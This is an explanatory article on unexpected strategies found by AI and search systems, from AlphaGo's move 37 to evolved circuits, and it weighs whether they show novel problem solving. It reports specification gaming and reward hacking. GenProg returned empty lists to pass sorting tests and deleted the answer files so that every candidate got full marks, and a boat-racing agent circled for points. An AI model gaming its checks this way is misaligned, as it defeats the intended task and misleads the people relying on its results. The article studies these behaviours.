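# Unanticipated strategies found by AI systems and what they show about novel problem solving

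## What counts as an unanticipated strategy

An unanticipated strategy is a solution that an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches and that its developers did not foresee, whether or not they welcome it. Researchers have shared stories of such solutions for decades. People now cite these stories as evidence about whether AI systems can solve new problems, including problems in the open world, where nobody has simplified the task in advance.

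The best-known case is a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators at first took the move, the 37th of the second game, for a mistake, as DeepMind's founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*. Other cases come from simulators. In the 1990s Karl Sims bred virtual creatures in a physics simulation, hoping for good jumpers. Some knocked two corners of their bodies together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which collects 32 anecdotes from fellow researchers.

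Their collection also includes a program repair that gamed its tests. Researchers tried GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs automatically, on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program to return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

The last kind of case is a software flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, which security specialists call a zero-day because the maintainers have had zero days to fix it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Calculating that percentage requires knowing the total number of vulnerabilities, so the score is weaker evidence of discovery than finding a flaw nobody had recorded.

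In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place AlphaGo's celebrated Go move on the same spectrum as cheats such as returning an empty list. A strategy's place on the spectrum depends on how well the stated task matched what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to tell the two ends apart.

### The terms of the debate

An *objective* is the score, reward or goal that developers train or tell a system to maximize. It stands in for what they want, but a system can meet the objective without doing what they want. In a Lego task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the system for the height of the red block's bottom face. The system flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. This is *specification gaming*, which means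 meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. It is also called reward hacking when the objective is a reward.

*Training* changes a system's internal numbers step by step in response to examples, called the *training data*. In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts, receives a reward such as points in a game, and shifts toward the actions that bring more reward over the long run, without being given the right answers. In *evolutionary search*, a computer generates many candidate designs, scores each with a formula (the fitness function), copies the high scorers with random changes, and repeats. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, a researcher evolving a walking robot might score each candidate by how far it gets before it falls. Only the score determines which designs are copied, so the process gives no weight to anything the formula leaves out.

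Evolution is a form of *search*, which generates many candidate solutions and keeps those that score best. Search on this scale usually needs a *verifier*, an automatic check of whether a candidate works. Examples include the rules of a game, a crash detector for software, and a proof checker in mathematics. GenProg's tests were also a verifier, but a candidate could pass them without working correctly.

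A *language model* is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and then produces text, including computer code. An *agent* is a system that takes actions toward a goal with little human supervision. A game-playing program can be an agent, and so can a language model that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and chooses what to try next. A language model acting as an agent works inside a *harness*, the software that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A modern language model's solution may therefore come from the text it learned from, from trial and error on such tasks, or from both.

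A *benchmark* is a standard test for comparing systems. Its scores mislead if the answers, or close variants of them, were in the training data, a problem known as *contamination*. This concern rests on a distinction between *in-distribution* problems, which resemble those a system trained on, and *out-of-distribution* problems, which differ from them in kind. There is no agreed measure of how far a problem must depart from the training data to differ in kind. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, by Hassabis's figure, so a game of any length soon reaches a board that the program has never encountered. But the rules, the opponent's aim and what counts as a win all stay the same, so few people would call the new board a new kind of problem.

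### Lovelace and Turing on surprise

The argument over whether a machine's surprising results matter is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

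Lovelace expected the Engine to produce results that no one had foreseen. She pointed out that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. One could even make up laws for a series and have the Engine compute numbers "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she doubted that this would be of much practical use. Her famous denial was about the method, which she thought had to come from a person.

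Turing (1950) considered a variant of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he answered. He explained that he either did not calculate enough to know what to expect or calculated in a hurry. He might assume, for example, that the voltage in two places was the same, and forget the assumption by the time the experiment was over. He suspected that the objection rested on the false belief that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences, a mistake he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to. Computer science supports him because, as Lehman and colleagues note, nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them.

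Turing thought his critic would probably still object that the surprise came from a creative mental act on Turing's own part and reflected no credit on the machine. Turing replied that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act whether the source is a man, a book or a machine. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the machine deserves credit.

A program can repeatedly surprise people without solving any problem. Another example in the same paper illustrates this, though Turing used it for a different purpose. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one.

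Turing went further in a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951, *Can digital computers think?* He granted that a computer can only do what people order it to do, but said that people may give an order without knowing what will follow from it, much as they can plant a seed without understanding germination. He believed that programming a machine to think would resemble teaching. His 1950 paper had already sketched a "child machine" that learns from reward and punishment signals, and had compared the experimenter's judgment of such machines to natural selection. If a program did something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, Turing would be "inclined to say that the machine had originated something". The word "interesting" adds a condition that his 1950 reply lacked, and the Manchester number program would probably not meet it.

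### Three claims that one surprise may seem to support

Someone who cites a surprising result as proof of what AI can do may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

In the weakest sense, or *designer surprise*, a solution is unanticipated if its developers failed to foresee it. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience, so the developers' own testimony is enough to establish it. The researchers also warn that a trick that looks obvious once explained may not have been obvious beforehand.

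A stronger claim is that the system solved a problem unlike those it was trained on, which is called *out-of-distribution generalization*. To test this claim, someone has to compare the problem with the system's training, because the developers' surprise doesn't show whether the problem was new to the system.

The strongest claim is that the system can find unanticipated strategies across open-ended real situations. Bengio and colleagues use "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way a system might be used. A single success is very weak evidence of performance in such settings. Better evidence would be a success rate over many varied situations, with the failures counted.

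The video game Breakout shows how the first claim can hold without the others. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In 2015 DeepMind presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, a reinforcement-learning agent that received only the screen's pixels, the available actions and the score. After training, it dug a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball slipped through and knocked out bricks from behind. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) called such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted", and *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games* (Jacobson, 2015) reported that the research team had not thought of tunnelling. There was designer surprise, then, but DQN found the tunnel in the game it had been practising, with the score as its guide throughout. Hassabis also told reporters at the time that it could not transfer what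 it learned from one situation to the next, something that even toddlers can do.

Later experiments on other Breakout agents measured the weakness. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained an agent that scored over 400 points, then changed the picture in four ways that would hardly bother a person, such as adding a brick-sized rectangle or diagonal lines in the background. The agent's best score fell to 3. Retraining it on an altered game took at least as long as training a new agent from scratch. But when a second network redrew each altered screen in the original style, the agent scored 300 or more on all four variants without further training. The agent had kept its skill at moving the paddle but could not recognize the same game when it looked different.

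Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, tested whether a trained Breakout agent aims at tunnels. They gave it boards on which one column had a single brick left, so that one good hit would open a tunnel. If the agent were aiming, it should have gone for that brick whichever column it was in. The agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly and a few bricks to the left somewhat quickly, but took about equally long over each of the others. The researchers also saw it send the ball to predictable places regardless of the board's layout.

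Neither team tested DQN itself, so its tunnel may have reflected a more general ability than these results suggest. Still, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that newer agents also systematically fail on simplified versions of the games they trained on, with changed colours or easier play, to which people adapt without trouble. All these agents learned narrow tasks, unlike a language model trained on a large part of the internet. The Breakout results show that we can't safely infer an ability to generalize from a surprising strategy, but whether a given language model can generalize needs its own evidence.

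An agent can also generalize a little without finding an unanticipated strategy. When Tosch and colleagues launched the ball at 72 different angles, some of which their agent may never have encountered in training, the agent handled most of them. Success on one hard problem doesn't establish the strongest claim either. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, describe leading systems as "jagged" because they answer expert-level science questions well but are prone to errors when counting the objects in an image.

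People interpret the evidence in four ways. Some consider finds like AlphaGo's move real discoveries, while others see a search process turning up gaps that the designers left open. A third group regards unknown software flaws as a fair test of novelty. A fourth trusts only controlled tests on unseen tasks, and looks for what the AI researcher François Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, the handling of situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. These groups disagree about several questions: to whom a solution has to be new; whether the novelty comes from the model, the search or the verifier; whether the finds are new kinds of solution or new instances of known kinds; whether gaming a test shows problem-solving ability; how much one can learn from anecdotes selected for being striking; and whether scores on puzzle benchmarks agree with real-world discoveries.

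## The view that these are real discoveries, argued from AlphaGo's move 37

People who call move 37 a discovery use the word for a solution that is good, that the system did not copy, and that experts can learn something from. It is not enough that the move surprised DeepMind. Turing's number program would fail this standard because its replies solved nothing, and a program that copied a forgotten move from an old game record would fail too. The system does not have to understand what it found or be able to explain it.

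### How AlphaGo chose a move

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. There are far too many continuations for a program to check them all, and it is hard to tell from an unfinished game who is ahead. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, addressed these problems with two kinds of neural network, a type of program with many internal numbers that training adjusts. A *policy network* proposes moves, and a *value network* estimates who will win.

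DeepMind trained the first policy network on 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play Go online. For each position, the network gave every legal move a probability, and training raised the probability of the move the human player had chosen. The network therefore learned to predict strong players' moves, which is not quite the same as learning which moves win.

The team then improved a copy of this network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training favoured the moves that led to wins, whether or not a person would have played them. The improved network then played new games against itself, and the team used these games to train the value network to estimate the chance of winning from any position.

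During a real game, AlphaGo combined the networks in a *tree search*, which explores the branching possibilities from the current position. It simulated one line of play after another, and at each step it followed the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(*a*) + *c* · P(*a*) · √N / (1 + n(*a*)).

Q(*a*) is the average result so far of the lines that went through move *a*, and P(*a*) is the policy network's probability for that move. The search has tried the move n(*a*) times, out of N tries from that position, and *c* is a constant. Early on, the second term dominates, so the search mostly follows the policy network's probabilities. As the search tries a move more often, the second term shrinks and the move's average result counts for more.

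When a line reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged two estimates of it, one from the value network and one from playing the game out to the end with a small, fast policy network. It then updated Q for every move along the line. When its thinking time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

Silver and colleagues took the move probabilities P from the network that imitated people. The self-play network was the stronger player, but it worked less well in the search, presumably because people consider a more varied range of promising moves. AlphaGo therefore searched first among the moves people were likely to play, but what it learned from self-play could lead it to choose others. The version that faced Lee Sedol worked in much the same way.

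### The fifth-line shoulder hit

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, on 10 March 2016. Move 37 was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it toward the edge of the board. Players normally do this on the fourth line from the edge, against a stone on the third. AlphaGo did it on the fifth line against a stone on the fourth, which lets the opponent extend along the fourth line and enclose an unusually large area at the side. In return, the attacker gets influence over the centre, which may never turn into territory.

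*Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains, in discussing another of the program's games, that players usually avoid accepting a certain loss for an uncertain gain. When AlphaGo played move 37, Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply.

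*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes the often-quoted figure of one in ten thousand as AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human player would make move 37. It is not the chance that AlphaGo would find the move. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so someone choosing among them at random would have played move 37 roughly thirty times as often as the estimate implies. But the network probably gave tiny probabilities to many terrible moves as well. The figure shows that the move was unlike human play, but we need separate evidence to judge how good it was.

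Hassabis calls the move decisive because the stone turned out to be perfectly placed to help AlphaGo win about a hundred moves later. But KataGo, a stronger open-source program that learned by self-play, rates the move as very good, though not the only good choice, and its estimate of who is winning barely changes when the move is played. Lee's reply was also sound.

KataGo also provides some support for the discovery view. Before any search, a recent version of its policy network gives move 37 a probability of about 25%, so a move that hardly any human would have considered is a natural candidate for a network that learned from its own games. The possible continuations are fairly simple, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, and professionals in 2016 lacked the intuition to do so. The move therefore doesn't look like a trick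 that only an enormous calculation could find.

### Whether AlphaGo copied it

The one-in-ten-thousand figure is evidence that AlphaGo didn't copy the move from people. If people had often played such a move in such positions, a network that imitated their games would have given it a higher probability. Every strong player already knew the shoulder hit, but AlphaGo used one where people would not have.

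AlphaGo Zero is a clearer case of discovery than AlphaGo because it had no human games to copy. It started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. In 2017 an earlier version, AlphaGo Master, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. A few months later AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 (Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). Ke concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

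That was an exaggeration. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied four centuries of Go openings and concluded that programs without human training data converged on much the same openings as people. Something similar happened in chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the internal representations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several games from their rules alone, without examples of human play.

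This convergence makes the programs' play less alien than Ke suggested, but it also supports the discovery view. A program that works out from the rules alone what people took centuries to learn must have some way of finding things out.

### What professionals learned from Go programs

By April 2017 professionals were already trying AlphaGo's ideas in official games. One was an early *3-3 invasion*, in which a player enters a corner at the point three lines from each edge. Textbooks had long advised against this in the opening because the standard continuation gave the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out some of the standard exchanges, so it still gained territory but gave the opponent less influence. Baker and Fan also report that Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top players, won a tournament game with AlphaGo's variation of another complicated corner sequence.

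Professionals could have adopted a few of the AI's moves as a fashion. To find out whether they got better, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo choose its best move in every position, then scored the human's move by how many percentage points lower its estimated chance of winning was than that of KataGo's move.

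Under their main measure, a game was more novel the sooner it departed from every earlier game in the database. If the first nine moves had occurred before in that order but the first ten had not, the tenth move was the novel one.

The quality of human play had hardly changed in 66 years. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman programs in 2017, and players began to depart from precedent earlier in the game. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points on average and novel ones by about 1.1. Even 0.6 points per move is a lot, because each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so the gain adds up to about 18 points.

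Before AlphaGo, a novel move scored about 0.6 points below a comparable familiar one, and afterwards it scored about 0.1 below. These results show that novel moves had almost caught up with familiar ones. They don't support the stronger claim, reported in Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, that novel moves had come to contribute more to good decisions than familiar ones.

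Players might simply have memorized the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still showed the improvement.
- They examined moves 21 to 50 separately. By move 21, 99% of games had left all known sequences, so players could hardly have memorized the right answers, but they still played better.
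- They singled out replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would no longer help. These replies had improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before the arrival of superhuman AI. Any human move that merely repeated one of those sequences would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

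Memorization may explain part of the change, but given these results, it probably doesn't explain all of it. The scores depend on KataGo's evaluations, so a player who picks up its style will score well. But KataGo is much stronger than any person, so a high rating from it is reasonable evidence that a move is good.

Better evidence that the programs caused the improvement comes from South Korea. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that players serving in the army, who had no access to an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

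None of this isolates the effect of new ideas, since a program that only pointed out mistakes after every game would also make people better without having discovered anything. The rise in novelty is harder to explain that way, especially because it also appeared among moves that KataGo would not have chosen. It fits former world champion Zhou Ruiyang's remark that AlphaGo made players feel freer and that no move seemed impossible any more. On that account, the programs gave professionals better moves and also led them to distrust some of their rules.

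Beheim's longer record, which covers 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024, shows that the change was limited. The mix of opening moves shifted abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. The main families of openings stayed the same. A much larger upheaval came in the 1930s, when young professionals such as Go Seigen and Kitani Minoru experimented with radically new openings.

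However, Beheim mostly analyses the first two moves, and many of the programs' improvements, such as AlphaGo's corner sequences, come later in the game. He accepts that the programs changed many standard sequences and that players improved. It is fair to call changes of this size discoveries, but not a revolution.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

The Go studies observed what players did once they had access to programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract particular ideas from a program and teach them. They call move 37 a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had, and they searched AlphaZero's chess for more such knowledge.

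When AlphaZero analyses a chess position, its network turns the board into thousands of internal numbers. The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They then searched the numbers for simple patterns that were consistently stronger or weaker along the preferred line, and treated each one as a candidate *concept*, a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task.

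Most candidates were useless or familiar, so the team filtered them. They looked only at positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether they could teach each concept to a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions of that type. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Finally, they kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

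Four chess grandmasters then took a three-stage test without being told what the concepts were. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in four positions for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same positions, and finally tackled new positions that used the same concepts.

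| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

One position illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square at once. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Chess players have long known how to provoke a weakness like this. The surprise came several moves later, when White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, because the pawn move had exposed Black's king. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. In another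 position illustrating the same concept, the grandmaster described part of AlphaZero's plan as "not natural".

This is the most direct evidence that experts can learn from what a program has found, but it is limited. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and accept that the exercise may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. A comparison group of grandmasters could have tested for that, but the study had none. It did include a comparison for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from positions that illustrated a concept. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

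### Discovery inside a closed game

Go and chess have fixed rules, and a computer can simulate every move perfectly. AlphaGo could therefore practise far more than any person could, with an indisputable result at the end of each game. Everyone also knew that move 37 was legal. Critics conclude that the program only chose among options the rules already allowed, which reveals little about problems where nobody can list the options or be sure what counts as success.

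Defenders reply that such a long list of options can't explain AlphaGo's choice. By Beheim's count, the first seven moves of Go allow about 94 quadrillion sequences, and people and machines have explored only a tiny fraction of the game. Writing an English novel isn't just a matter of selection either, even though every possible novel is a sequence of familiar letters and punctuation marks.

Human experts work within the same rules, and nobody denies that they make discoveries. Lee Sedol made one three days after move 37. He had lost the first three games and was in trouble in the fourth when, at move 78, he wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre of the board. AlphaGo had put the chance of that move, too, at about one in ten thousand. It replied badly, and its estimate of its chances of winning did not fall until several moves later. It lost the game, its only defeat of the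 match.

If Lee's move 78 was a creative find, then Go's fixed rules can't be a reason to deny that AlphaGo's move 37 was one too. The two moves also contradict the idea that machines calculate and people use intuition. Lee's move succeeded in a sharp tactical fight that depended on exact calculation, while AlphaGo's depended on a broad judgment about the whole board. Sharp tactical fights are still the weakest part of the best programs' play, and professionals occasionally out-calculate them there.

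The comparison with Lee is evidence against the claim that nothing inside a closed game can be a discovery, but it doesn't show that AlphaGo's method would work outside such a game. AlphaGo's value network learned from millions of simulated games, each with a winner determined by the rules. Lee became a strong player without them, and most real problems offer nothing comparable. Even within Go, strong programs have serious weaknesses in unusual positions, and Hassabis himself considers inventing a game as deep as Go a further step that AlphaGo did not take.

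## The view that search finds gaps the designers left

One explanation of unanticipated strategies is that the designers overlooked something, whereas calling move 37 a discovery credits the program. An *optimizer*, meaning any procedure that keeps whatever scores best, will eventually find something the designers forgot to rule out if it tries enough candidates. The result surprises the designers because their understanding of the task was incomplete. People who hold this view conclude that the surprise reveals a lot about that understanding and very little about any insight in the system.

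The best evidence for the view comes from systems built before 2021. These were mostly small programs that started from random settings and were trained on a single task, so they could not have learned their strategies from human writing, as a language model might.

### The evolutionary loop

Evolutionary search is the clearest example of a program finding a gap without looking for one. It starts with random candidates, each a list of numbers or instructions describing, for example, a creature's body and how its joints move. In each round, or generation, the candidates with the highest scores are the most likely to become parents of the next population. The program makes random changes, called mutations, to copies of the parents and often combines parts of two of them.

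Suppose a researcher wants to evolve creatures that walk, and scores each one by how far its centre of mass travels horizontally in 10 seconds. A creature that walks at 0.5 metres per second scores 5 metres. Another candidate is a rigid tower, 20 metres tall, that can't walk. Its centre of mass starts 10 metres up and lands about 10 metres to the side of the base when the tower topples. If the tower starts one degree off vertical, it hits the ground after about six seconds, within the time limit. It scores about 10 metres, twice as much as the walker, so it gets more offspring.

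Small random changes also produce a tower more easily than a body that walks. Walking requires several body parts to move in the right order, and most changes to a half-working leg make it worse. A falling tower needs no such coordination, and it scores about half its height, so each extra metre of height adds about half a metre to the score. The program doesn't choose the tower over walking, because the loop contains no description of walking.

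Lehman and colleagues report that Karl Sims ran into this problem in 1994, when he scored virtual creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motions but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some somersaulting to travel further. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to collapse before measuring its speed. In the example above, the same fix would cut the tower's score to zero and leave the walker's at 5.

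When designers close one gap, the search can find another. Peter Krcah bred creatures for jumping and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some scores rose nearly tenfold. The new top scorers had a heavy head on a long pole, and they toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

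### Gaps in the score

The same thing happens in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for making progress around it. The team had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

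GenProg, the repair program that learned to return an empty list, found other gaps of this kind. In one experiment, researchers scored each candidate program by comparing its output with the correct output, stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to every candidate in the population. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none.

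A gap in the score can also make a system look more capable than it is. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, whose experiment is in the same collection, wanted to evolve neural networks that learned during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some networks scored very well although they had almost no internal connections and ignored most of what their sensors received. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every other object. If nobody had looked inside the networks, their high scores would have been mistaken for evidence of learning. The researchers solved the problem by shuffling the order.

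### Gaps in the simulated world

Designers also leave gaps in the *simulator*, because it computes only approximately what would happen in the world. Sims's simulator moved time forward in small steps and calculated each new position from the motion at the start of the step. This works well for ordinary movement, but errors build up when something moves very fast. Some of his swimming creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and gained enough energy from the errors to shoot through the water.

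William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping for something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms on the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team answered, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists repaired the model, but the next result broke a different law, and they ended the collaboration.

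In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once. The winning programs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

A search doesn't need any information about a flaw in order to find it, as experiments on the Atari game Q\*bert illustrate. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it with a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s. Their network had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, written together as θ. In each round they made 798 copies, added different random noise to each, let the copies play and ranked them by score. They then computed the next network as

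θ<sub>new</sub> = θ + σ · (w<sub>1</sub>ε<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>ε<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>50</sub>ε<sub>50</sub>).

Here ε<sub>1</sub> is the noise that produced the best score, ε<sub>2</sub> the noise that produced the second best, and so on through the top 50. The constant σ sets the size of the changes, and the weights w are larger for higher ranks. The formula shifts the network toward the random changes that helped. It doesn't include the game's rules, and it uses the scores only to rank the changes.

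One of the trained networks completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million points, when the game should have moved on to the second level. The previous record was around 24,000. Chrabaszcz and his colleagues could not explain why this happened. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug either, though people had been playing the game for decades.

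The find is impressive, but the network could not reliably repeat it. When the researchers ran the same network 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, 22 of the runs ended with low scores. They had also trained three networks with these settings, and only one averaged more than 17,000 points. The network had learned a way of playing that only sometimes created the conditions the bug required. One would expect this if the search had found the gap by chance and the network had not learned how it worked.

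### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a richer case that is harder for this view to explain. Two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator, in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Either team could lock objects in place. The hiders received a reward of 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team was rewarded for touching a box or a ramp. The seekers could not move during the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

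Each team practised against the other, so every successful strategy set the opponents a new problem.

| Strategy | Games played before it appeared (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
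| Seekers ride boxes to the shelters | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the final figure and reports that the first four strategies didn't surprise the team. The researchers thought locking the ramps would end the contest, since it seemed to leave the seekers without tools. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the arena, which the team called box surfing.

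Box surfing was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. If an agent held on to the box beneath it while pushing, the box moved with it. A person standing on a crate can't cross a room that way. The strategy surprised the researchers because they had misunderstood their own simulator. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the project that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

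But the shelters and ramps are harder to explain as gaps the designers left. These strategies didn't depend on an error in the physics, and the agents weren't rewarded directly for them. The agents found uses for objects that the designers had simply placed in the environment. The strategies were not very surprising, because the designers had expected something like them, but they look more like problem solving than box surfing does.

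Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents' skills carried over to other tasks. They designed five tests that used the same kinds of objects and controls as hide-and-seek, then trained the agents further on each. In three of the tests, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both agents that started from scratch and agents that had practised by exploring unfamiliar situations. One of the other two tests was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents had already played hundreds of millions of games in which hiders built shelters, but they learned this task slightly more slowly than the agents that started from scratch, though they ended up equally good.

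The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were so entangled with the rest of what the network had learned that further training could not easily reuse them. Whatever the cause, the result supports the narrow reading that the agents could build shelters in one game but had no general ability to build them.

### Which strategies survive outside the simulator

A strategy that depends on an error in a physics engine fails in the real world, where the error doesn't exist. A simulated swimmer that gains free energy by twitching would gain none in real water, and Feldt's braking software would have subjected a real aircraft to enormous forces. Such strategies are still useful for testing. Feldt's experience led him to propose using evolutionary search to find software bugs, and researchers later recognized this as important early work in that field.

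The falling towers, by contrast, obey the laws of physics. Sims rejected them only because falling wasn't what he meant by locomotion. A strategy can therefore work in the real world and still be useless to the person who asked for it.

An experiment without a simulator tests the gap view more strictly. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes how Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit directly on a chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which has small logic units, or cells, that software can reconfigure and reconnect. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

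A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson provided none. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to tell apart, and many people thought the task impossible. He began with 50 random strings of bits, loaded each onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order and measured the output. He scored each string by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. He copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each.

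The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 3,500 the behaviour looked right apart from rare spikes, which disappeared at around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

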